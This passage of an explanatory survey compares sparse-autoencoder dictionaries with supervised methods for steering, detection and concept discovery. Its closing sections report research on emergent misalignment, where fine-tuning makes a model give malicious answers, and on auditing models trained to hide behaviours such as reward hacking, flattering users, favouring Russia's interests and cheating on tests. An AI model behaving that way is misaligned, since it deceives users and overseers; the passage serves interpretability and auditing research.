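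The supervised dictionary can also reveal information that an SAE has largely missed. The same head represents both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either one affects the model's output by a similar amount. In the best case, the SAEs had a reasonably matching latent for 85% of indirect-object names but only 10% of subject names. The supervised vectors for the indirect object were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank that part of the activations and trained new SAEs, more latents for subject names appeared, so the original SAEs had represented the attribute with the longer vectors better.

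## Steering the model's output

Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes in order to change the output. For example, an experimenter might raise a latent for baseball and ask for a poem, to see whether the poem is about baseball. Unlike the RAVEL swaps, this test has no correct answer known in advance. The output can fail by ignoring baseball, by not being a poem, or by being gibberish, so researchers use another language model to grade it. The score depends on the dictionary, but also on the grader, how much the experimenter raised the latent, and how they chose it.

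### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of some direction $w$ to the activation at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The direction can be a difference-in-means vector, a probe's weight vector or a latent's decoder direction, so the same operation works for both dictionaries and baselines.

With an SAE, the experimenter can also clamp a latent to a fixed value, as Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2024 to make a model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. If latent $i$ has decoder direction $d_i$ and the experimenter sets it to $c$ while keeping the reconstruction error, the result is

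$$x' = x + (c - h_i)\, d_i$$

Suppose the activation is $(3, 1)$, the decoder direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the latent's current value is 2. Adding 10 times the direction gives $(9, 9)$. Clamping the latent to 10 adds only 8 times the direction and gives $(7.8, 7.4)$. Where the latent is inactive, the two operations are identical. The unlearning experiments clamped latents only where they fired, but for steering, experimenters clamp them at every token to make the concept appear where it would otherwise be absent.

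Steering has no effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates this with a latent that promotes forms of the word "hair". At a moderate strength, the model continued the prompt "She saw" with text about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over.

### How AxBench works

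Most of this debate is about *AXBENCH*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It tests detection and steering on the same concepts, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, using the chat version of each model. For each of these four sites, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote each description from text that activates the latent.

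The supervised methods need examples, so Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write them. Each concept has 144 training examples, half positive and half negative. Each example pairs an instruction with a response, which works in the concept if the example is positive and is Gemma's default response if it is negative. The detection test uses about 72 further texts per concept and adds harder negatives that use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

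For the steering test, each method steers Gemma on 10 ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. The judge gives every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. Five instructions serve to pick the best strength for that concept, and the other five provide the reported score. The overall score of a response is the harmonic mean of its three grades:

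$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{instruction}}} + \dfrac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same scoring and published some of their outputs. With an alcohol latent raised, Gemma answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir", then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave this response 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. With a China latent raised, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

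### The scores

Wu and colleagues introduced their own supervised method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction $w$ of length 1 for both detection and steering. At token $t$, the detection value is $a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t \cdot w)$. During training, the method adds the direction at every token, with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ largest detection values in the text:

$$x_t' = x_t + \bar{a}_{\text{top-}k}\, w$$

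Training adjusts $w$ so that this addition makes the example responses more probable, and penalizes detection values outside the top $k$. The direction must therefore both detect the concept and help produce it. To test the direction, the experimenter adds it at a chosen strength, as with the other directions.

These are averages over the four sites:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
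|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

To steer by prompting, the experimenter has a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then puts that instruction before the user's request. In the detection test, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present.

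A steering score of 0.165 is very low, equivalent to 11% of responses scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0. The gap between SAEs and difference-in-means is less striking, and it nearly disappears at layer 31 of the larger model, where SAEs scored 0.140 and difference-in-means scored 0.158. At that layer, difference-in-means beat SAEs on only 52% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

In the detection test, a classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, had an average AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in text written by language models. An AUROC above 0.9 therefore doesn't require a good representation of the concept, although SAEs still did much worse than the word counter, at 0.695.

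### Why better detection did not improve steering

Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs.

A small example shows how a perfect detector can be a poor steering direction. Suppose a concept moves activations along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated property, such as formality, moves them along $(1, 1)$. A text with amount $c$ of the concept and amount $n$ of formality has the activation $(c + n,\; n)$. To detect the concept, a probe has to cancel out formality, which it can do with the weights $w = (1, -1)$:

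$$w \cdot x = (c + n) - n = c$$

Adding the same vector to steer the model raises the concept by 2 but also lowers formality by 1, since $(1, -1) = 2\,(1, 0) - (1, 1)$. The direction that changes only the concept is $(1, 0)$. Difference-in-means would find it if formal texts were equally common among the positive and negative examples. This may partly explain why difference-in-means steered better than the probe despite nearly identical detection scores. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about SAEs, citing work on brain imaging, and treat a latent's decoder direction rather than its encoder weights as the feature.

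The example doesn't explain the SAE result, because the benchmark already uses the encoder for detection and the decoder direction for steering. But the selection rule depends only on when a latent fires. A latent may fire reliably on school-related text because later layers use that information to interpret the next sentence. Increasing that latent's activation might not make the model write about schools. ReFT-r1 avoids this problem because it is trained directly for its effect on the output.

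### Whether a low score means a bad dictionary

Taking the concepts from the SAEs' own latents guarantees that every concept has a latent with a matching description, but it can still put SAEs at a disadvantage. The descriptions can be wrong, and a wrong description hurts only the SAE method. Suppose Neuronpedia describes a latent as "references to legal contracts" when it fires on numbered lists. GPT-4o-mini writes training responses about contracts, and difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 learn a direction from those responses. The prompting method instructs Gemma to mention contracts. The SAE method raises the latent for numbered lists, but the judge checks whether the output mentions contracts.

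The detection scores suggest that this happens often. Both SAE rows of the table use the same dictionary. If the descriptions were accurate, the latent with the matching description would usually be about the best detector available, but another latent was often far better. Much of the poor detection score therefore comes from the descriptions rather than from a lack of suitable latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that the poor SAE results partly reflect this.

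Steering can also fail because a correctly described latent responds to the concept without producing it, or because the experimenter chose the wrong strength or layer. The details of the intervention can matter a great deal. AxBench's supervised steering vector baseline, which learns a direction to make the example responses more probable, scored 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a constant direction with much the same objective and got 0.633 at that site. The 0.024 therefore does not show that no useful direction existed there.

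So the score of 0.165 applies to the combination of a Gemma Scope SAE, automatic descriptions, one latent per concept and a particular way of adding that latent. As with a failed removal, the low score is evidence against the dictionary only if it stays low when the experimenter changes the descriptions and the choice of latents.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues changed the method for choosing latents. They started with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens the latent would promote if there were no layers in between. They used the top 20 tokens as a rough description of what the latent should make the model write.

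From these tokens they compute two scores. The input score looks at the tokens in a large corpus on which the latent fires most strongly, and gives the share that are also in the top 20. The output score measures what happens when they steer. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent strongly. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

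$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. It takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

They computed both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Latents with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores were in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. A latent in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no useful effect, and at very high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The "hair" latent, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Selecting latents by what activates them would miss the "hair" latent and might well pick the "primary" one.

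They then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents whose output score was above a threshold:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Their rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
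| Prompting as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's figures. Their own unfiltered rerun scored much higher than those figures, and relative to it the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun differed because they sampled other instructions or because the judge is unstable. They did not rerun ReFT-r1, whose score of 0.401 might also have been higher under their conditions, so the SAE's apparent win at layer 31 is uncertain.

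The filtered averages also include only the concepts whose latents passed, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover every concept. If 100 of 500 latents passed and averaged 0.546, counting the other 400 as failures, scored as zero, would lower the average to 0.109. That figure would be too low for somebody browsing for latents that work, since they can use the filter to find them, but about right for somebody who wants a particular concept and finds that its latent failed the filter.

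Still, the layer 20 result is good evidence that AxBench's average mixes latents that steer fairly well with many that hardly steer. Combining several latents doesn't easily solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several statistical rules for ranking latents. With every rule, adding more latents stopped improving steering beyond some number, because latents with little effect or the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

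### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They took 11 forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network where users tag their posts by topic. They then looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that fire on posts with a given tag.

Each latent becomes a simple classifier. It predicts the tag if it is active on more than a share $\tau$ of the post's tokens, with $\tau$ chosen separately for each pair of latent and tag. The match is then scored by a version of F1 that allows for how common the tag is:

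$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN}, \qquad k = \frac{\pi\,(1 - \pi_0)}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share of 0.001. If 1% of posts have the tag, $k$ is about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten false negatives. This favours latents that rarely fire strongly on posts without the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped rare tags and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

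For steering, they clamped each latent to 20 values between 100 and 575 and picked the best value for each by cross-validation. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each concept, so choosing it per latent is unlikely to explain much of the difference. But the later paper presents this as a change from AxBench, which it describes as using one strength for all latents.

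On several forums, the SAE scores were about level with AxBench's LoRA baseline at both layers tested, but below prompting. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly disappeared on the judge's concept grade alone, so the latents usually produced the topics named in their labels. The SAEs lost points mainly on fluency and relevance. The same pipeline failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different public set of SAEs.

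Two comparisons help show where the improvement came from. When Jørgensen and Hansen clamped 100 random latents and graded them by their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were about as low as AxBench's, so clamping alone did not explain the improvement. They also graded the latents selected by their pipeline using Neuronpedia descriptions instead of the tags. These latents scored higher than random ones, even when the pipeline left out the output score, so some of the gain came from picking different latents and not just from labeling them better. The output score contributed only modestly, which is surprising given the results of Arad and colleagues. Perhaps a latent that is active throughout posts on a topic usually also promotes that topic.

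### How far the comparison with AxBench holds

AxBench samples concepts at random from the list of descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for the best matches to a set of tags. They showed that the dictionaries contain some latents that steer well, which couldn't be seen from AxBench's average. Their result doesn't show that a typical latent steers well, or that a latent exists for every concept a user might want.

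The tags also seem to be easier concepts than those in AxBench. They include China, alcohol and dinosaurs, whereas AxBench has concepts such as programming code with syntax errors. Prompting scored higher on the tags too, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood these simpler labels better. Their comparison between SAEs and prompting is fair in this respect, because both used the same tags. But they compare these results with a LoRA score from AxBench's concepts, which is unfair because LoRA might also have scored higher if they had trained it on the tags.

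AxBench's LoRA score may be a weak baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a LoRA for each of 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-2B, choosing each concept's learning rate from results on the other 499. These LoRAs scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 for AxBench's LoRA on the same model.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where the language model judge gave 0 for a concept that was plainly present or close to it. For example, when a Spain latent was raised, Gemma wrote a code example with its comment and message in Spanish, but the judge gave it no credit for Spain. In a small trial, Danish students graded some outputs more generously than the judge did, though there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

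Neither study completely separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the dictionaries. A cleaner test would fix a list of concepts in advance, have people choose the best latent for each concept in each of several dictionaries, and run ReFT-r1 and LoRA on the same list. Concepts without a suitable latent would still count in the average. Differences between dictionaries would then be unlikely to come from the labels, and the number of concepts without a suitable latent would also be a useful result.

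### Prompting as a rival

Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since chat models are trained to follow instructions. AxBench also has a second language model write the prompt, as *HyperSteer* (2025) describes. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on its purpose. A company that wants its chatbot to mention baseball can prompt it to do so. By the standard of task-relative adequacy, an SAE that scores 0.165 when prompting scores 0.894 is inadequate for that job, however good its latents are.

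Prompting is less relevant if the comparison is meant to judge the decomposition, because prompting doesn't use one. Even with a perfectly accurate dictionary, a model could respond better to an instruction than to steering along one direction, since the instruction affects every layer and can affect each token differently. Prompting is useful mainly as a check that the model can express the concept and that the judge can recognise it. If prompting also scores near zero on a concept, the SAE's failure on it is only weak evidence against the decomposition.

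Heyman and Vandeputte make the difference measurable. They ran the same response through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted the activations, which shows what the instruction did at each token. It changed some tokens strongly and others barely at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They then trained directions to imitate these changes, in some versions with a strength that depends on the token:

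$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot u + b)\, w$$

Training sets the vectors $u$ and $w$ and the offset $b$. A version that does this at every layer scored 1.120 on AxBench's concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, slightly above the 1.075 for prompting.

A single constant direction, trained to imitate the instruction's effect and added only at layer 20, scored 0.903 on the larger model. The SAE scored 0.191 on that model under the same restriction, so being limited to one direction at one layer can't explain its low score. A direction that steered well existed, but the SAE procedure did not supply it. Similarly, distributed alignment search could separate country from continent where SAE latents could not. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the same training gave only 0.311. The trained direction also had the usual advantage over the SAE, because its training data came from the written descriptions,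 while a latent's description may be wrong.

AxBench's score also leaves out most kinds of damage from steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on 500 AxBench concepts and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusals and truthfulness, among others. None of the methods that change activations expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without doing more damage overall. This was true even of Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, despite its higher AxBench score. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting raised the concept grade by 0.96 and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.11, while difference-in-means raised the concept grade by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. The table with these figures omits methods that raised the overall score by less than 0.1. Both SAE methods are missing from it, as is a control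 that computes difference-in-means from randomly divided examples.

A more useful way to judge a decomposition is to compare it with another representation of the same activations, using the same steering procedure for both. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) comes closer to this. It steers text towards six levels of an educational scale, such as "understand" and "create", by optimising sparse features, and includes a dense optimisation baseline. With AxBench's scoring, the sparse version was best on five of the six levels, but it was only slightly ahead of the dense one on "understand" (0.950 to 0.907) and "evaluate" (1.399 to 1.389).

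## Finding concepts nobody had labelled

Most of the tests so far begin with a concept the experimenter already has in mind. The information used to score the results can also be used to train a direction for that concept, which gives supervised methods an advantage.

For detection, the advantage can be made exact. In a basic ReLU SAE, a latent's activation value is above a threshold $\tau \geq 0$ exactly when

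$$w \cdot x + b > \tau, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad w \cdot x > \tau - b$$

Thresholding a single latent gives a linear classifier on the raw activation, and a supervised method could choose the same weights and offset. The best linear classifier is therefore at least as accurate as the best single latent. A latent can outperform a trained classifier only if the labels are too few or too misleading for training to find a good direction. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAEs even with very few labels, so this argument doesn't explain every case where SAEs do worse. But it suggests that a dictionary's usefulness may lie in tasks where nobody can supply the labels.

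### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. They distinguish detection, steering and unlearning, where the concept is given, from discovery tasks, where the concept is the output, as when a publisher wants to know which properties of a headline predict clicks. They don't rule out that SAEs could become competitive on known concepts too.

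"Unknown" here means that the researcher doesn't know a concept is relevant to the task, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. A probe trained on clicks gives only one direction, which mixes concepts together, whereas a dictionary gives separate candidates that the researcher can search for those that correlate with clicks.

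Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a researcher has got the idea of "mentions being surprised" from a latent, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and stop using the latent. A latent that missed a third of the headlines mentioning surprise would be a poor detector but might still have led the researcher to the right concept.

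The evidence for their claim is weaker than the argument. One of their two main positive examples is a method that the same five people developed. The other is Anthropic's study of how a model writes rhyming couplets, which used a close relative of SAEs. After a first line ending in "grab it", the researchers found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. The discovery is striking, but it doesn't show how another method would have done. SAEs would also appear better at discovery if discovery studies had used weaker baselines.

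Some tasks fall between the two kinds, such as SHIFT, where the intended concept is an input but the unwanted one can be an output.

### How to score a discovery

A discovery method produces hypotheses, and the obvious check is to test them on data the method hasn't seen. This matters more than in ordinary probing because the search covers so many candidates. If 1,000 latents are unrelated to clicks, about 50 will still pass a significance test at the 5% level.

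Suppose an experimenter hides 20 patterns in a dataset, and a method proposes 30 hypotheses. Fifteen of them hold on fresh data, and those 15 cover 8 of the 20 patterns. The method's precision is 15/30 = 0.5 and its recall is 8/20 = 0.4. Nobody has a full list of the patterns in real data, so there the experimenter can measure precision but not recall.

Neither number measures how useful the hypotheses are. The hypothesis that reviews expressing disappointment get low ratings will hold on any new set of reviews, but a restaurant learns nothing from it. The time an investigator needs also matters, since a slow method may find the same patterns as a fast one. Kantamneni and Engels suggest that SAEs might do best on a benchmark that required a lot of interpretability work in a short time.

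### HypotheSAEs step by step

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe HypotheSAEs, the method behind Peng's first positive case, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same article and recorded their clicks.

HypotheSAEs first uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole text. It then trains a TopK SAE with roughly a thousand latents on these embeddings, whereas the SAEs in earlier sections split a language model's activations token by token. HypotheSAEs uses its SAE to learn about headlines, so its success is little evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a language model works.

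The next step selects latents that predict the outcome. With $y$ for the outcomes and $Z$ for the table of latent values, one row per text, it finds coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The method adjusts $\lambda$ until the number of remaining latents equals the number of hypotheses the researcher wants, which was 20 in the main experiments. For yes-or-no outcomes, it uses a logistic version.

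Finally, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a selected latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times per latent. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses each description to classify 200 other texts, and the method keeps the description with the best F1.

A good latent can lead to a bad hypothesis if its description is wrong. Movva and colleagues put a limit on this loss. Let $Z$ now indicate whether one latent fires and $\hat Z$ whether the text fits the description. For an outcome between 0 and 1, define the separation as

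$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 0]\,\big|$$

and $S(\hat Z)$ in the same way. Then

$$S(\hat Z) \;\geq\; S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0], \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Suppose a latent fires on 10% of texts and separates outcomes by 0.20, and its description also fits 10% of texts. If the description's precision and recall are both 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the description must separate outcomes by at least 0.09. If both are 0.8, the loss could be as high as 0.22, which is more than the original separation, so the theorem no longer guarantees any separation. Most of the headline hypotheses that held up had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, and for effects this small the check on fresh data gives more assurance than the theorem.

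### The results and the baselines

For that check, GPT-4o-mini labels held-out texts for each of the 20 hypotheses, and a single regression predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of labels. A hypothesis counts if its coefficient is significant at $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. Using one regression penalises near-duplicates, since a second version of the same idea adds little predictive information.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics, which a language model names. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. The datasets were the headlines, restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party.

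| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Time and cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 9.6 hours, $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC were limited to 20,000 training texts because they need a language model to label every text for every hypothesis. On the full 200,000 reviews, either would have cost over $500 and taken 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. The limit did not affect the headlines, which had only 8,800 training examples. HypotheSAEs had its largest lead there, so its extra training data elsewhere doesn't explain the whole result.

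The SAE itself also seems to matter. Peng and colleagues report that selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, without an SAE, produced worse hypotheses.

The count of 45 is generous in some ways. It includes three overlapping hypotheses about restaurant reviews: rude or aggressive staff, criticism of the staff's attitude, and rude or unprofessional behaviour from staff or management. One of the best predictors of a Republican speech is the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine request in the Senate, which Republicans controlled at the time. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a possible remedy by changing the selection step to account for other variables the researcher specifies. Someone studying Congress could then look for differences that remain after allowing for whether a speech is procedural.

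Movva and colleagues also tested for novelty by adding their 15 headline hypotheses to five from an earlier study that had used a language model. All 15 remained significant, and the AUC for predicting the more popular headline rose from 0.59 to 0.70. The new hypotheses therefore added information to the earlier five, but the test doesn't show that marketing researchers would have found them surprising.

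Recall can be measured only when the true concepts are known. In one such test, HypotheSAEs had to find five topics from labels showing only whether each Wikipedia article belonged to any of them. It matched two exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*. Its other three were too broad or too narrow, such as New York State routes instead of roads in the northeastern United States. Its average F1 against the true topics was 0.58, while BERTopic, a clustering method, scored 0.48. On a similar test with congressional bills, the two scored 0.67 and 0.65. Clustering is therefore competitive when the hidden concepts are broad topics.

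Economists also use this approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes an SAE pretrained on an outside corpus and applies statistical tests to the many concepts the SAE produces.

### Asking a language model to read the data

The same approach can reveal differences between two language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that passes both models' responses through a third "reader" model with an SAE and looks for latents that fire more often on one model's responses. Nick and Lily's post about the work, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, compares latents to tags on each text and reports that Grok 4 takes more care than other leading models to state its assumptions.

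A language model can also read the responses without an SAE. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this directly. Their baseline has a language model list the differences between each pair of responses, groups similar differences, and summarises each group as a hypothesis. Both methods worked from responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and a judge checked the hypotheses on 500 others. For each hypothesis,

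$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where it applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks the right model}}{\text{pairs where it applies}}$$

Accuracy and frequency can differ widely. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 pairs).

Across three comparisons, the SAE and the language model produced hypotheses with similar accuracy and frequency, but the language model's were more abstract. For example, when a new version of Gemini began using more tables, the language model's hypothesis was about tables, while the SAE's was about pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model detected that the model trained on financial advice wrote shorter responses, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

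Neither method discovered that another model had been trained to assume its users were female. The assumption never appeared in words in the collected responses, so a method that reads only responses could not find it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. They also point out that their scores evaluate only the hypotheses a method produces, not the differences it misses.

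This result weakens the case for SAEs in small studies, where a language model can read every text. HypotheSAEs is still much cheaper on hundreds of thousands of texts, at least at early 2025 prices. SAEs might also have an advantage in studying a model's internals, because activations may contain information that never reaches the output.

### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied an SAE to the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and wanted to know what had changed inside the model.

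Their SAE had 2.1 million latents. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning had raised their average activation. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled the behaviour. The strongest fired on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Raising it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents related to sarcasm.

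Researchers already knew about the behaviour but not its explanation, and they had not trained the SAE to find characters or sarcasm. The latent also had some value as a warning, because it became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the misalignment test detected anything.

Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions would have, but they didn't run a timed comparison. The SAE may not explain their success, because reasoning models they trained to give bad answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or a similar character. Someone reading that text could have arrived at the persona hypothesis without an SAE, although they would still have needed a direction to test it by steering.

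The known behaviour also guided the search, since the 44 prompts had been chosen to elicit it. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person reading through 100 latents might have noticed them. But Wang and colleagues don't know how well the second step, testing which latents cause the behaviour, would work without knowing what behaviour to look for. They call their study a relatively straightforward case, because the behaviour was conspicuous and the fine-tuning was brief.

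A latent's activation can also rise simply because the model has been trained on more text about cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that changes due to the subject matter cancel out.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing exercise, investigators examine a model that somebody has deliberately given a hidden behaviour. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. This count alone can't show how much an SAE contributes, because a team that succeeds with an SAE might have succeeded without it, and the experiment can't be repeated with the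 same people once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens of its own, it made 10 guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

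The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than in the usual chat format. SAEs helped little on any type of target model.

SAEs did help in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The SAE raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 by pointing the agent to latents related to regulation and criticism of government. But three other tools reached 14 or 15 in 16. Without those results for comparison, this case would have looked like strong evidence for SAEs.

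The low overall score could be due to the agent or the tool's design rather than the dictionary. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool showed SAE latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent had this relevant evidence but asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. The tool also showed the strongest latents on each token, whereas Wang and colleagues had looked for latents that changed during fine-tuning, which would filter out what the model was already doing. The same dictionary might do better in AuditBench if the tool also compared latents before and after fine-tuning.

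### What a fair discovery benchmark would need

A fair benchmark would hide known answers so that it could count misses as well as successes. It would also include some models or datasets with nothing hidden. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model. Some of the hidden answers should rarely appear in the output, like the assumption about users' gender, because examining the activations can help most with these.

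Each group of investigators would need the same data, time and budget. One group would have no dictionary but every other tool, including clustering and a language model to read the data. Another could have a dictionary of random directions with automatic descriptions, presented in the same way as the real one. If that group did as well as the group with the real dictionary, the benefit would come from having a list of ideas to try rather than from the trained latents.

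The benchmark also needs many investigations. Suppose three of four teams with an SAE succeed and only one of four without it does. If the SAE made no difference and four of the eight teams were going to succeed anyway, dividing them at random would put at least three of those four in the SAE group 24% of the time. Agents make larger samples practical, but an agent may ignore evidence that a person would follow up, so at least some of the trials should use people. The benchmark should also record whether the right latent appeared on the investigator's screen, to distinguish dictionaries that never show it from those whose evidence the investigator overlooks.

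## Whether the scores measure the quality of a dictionary

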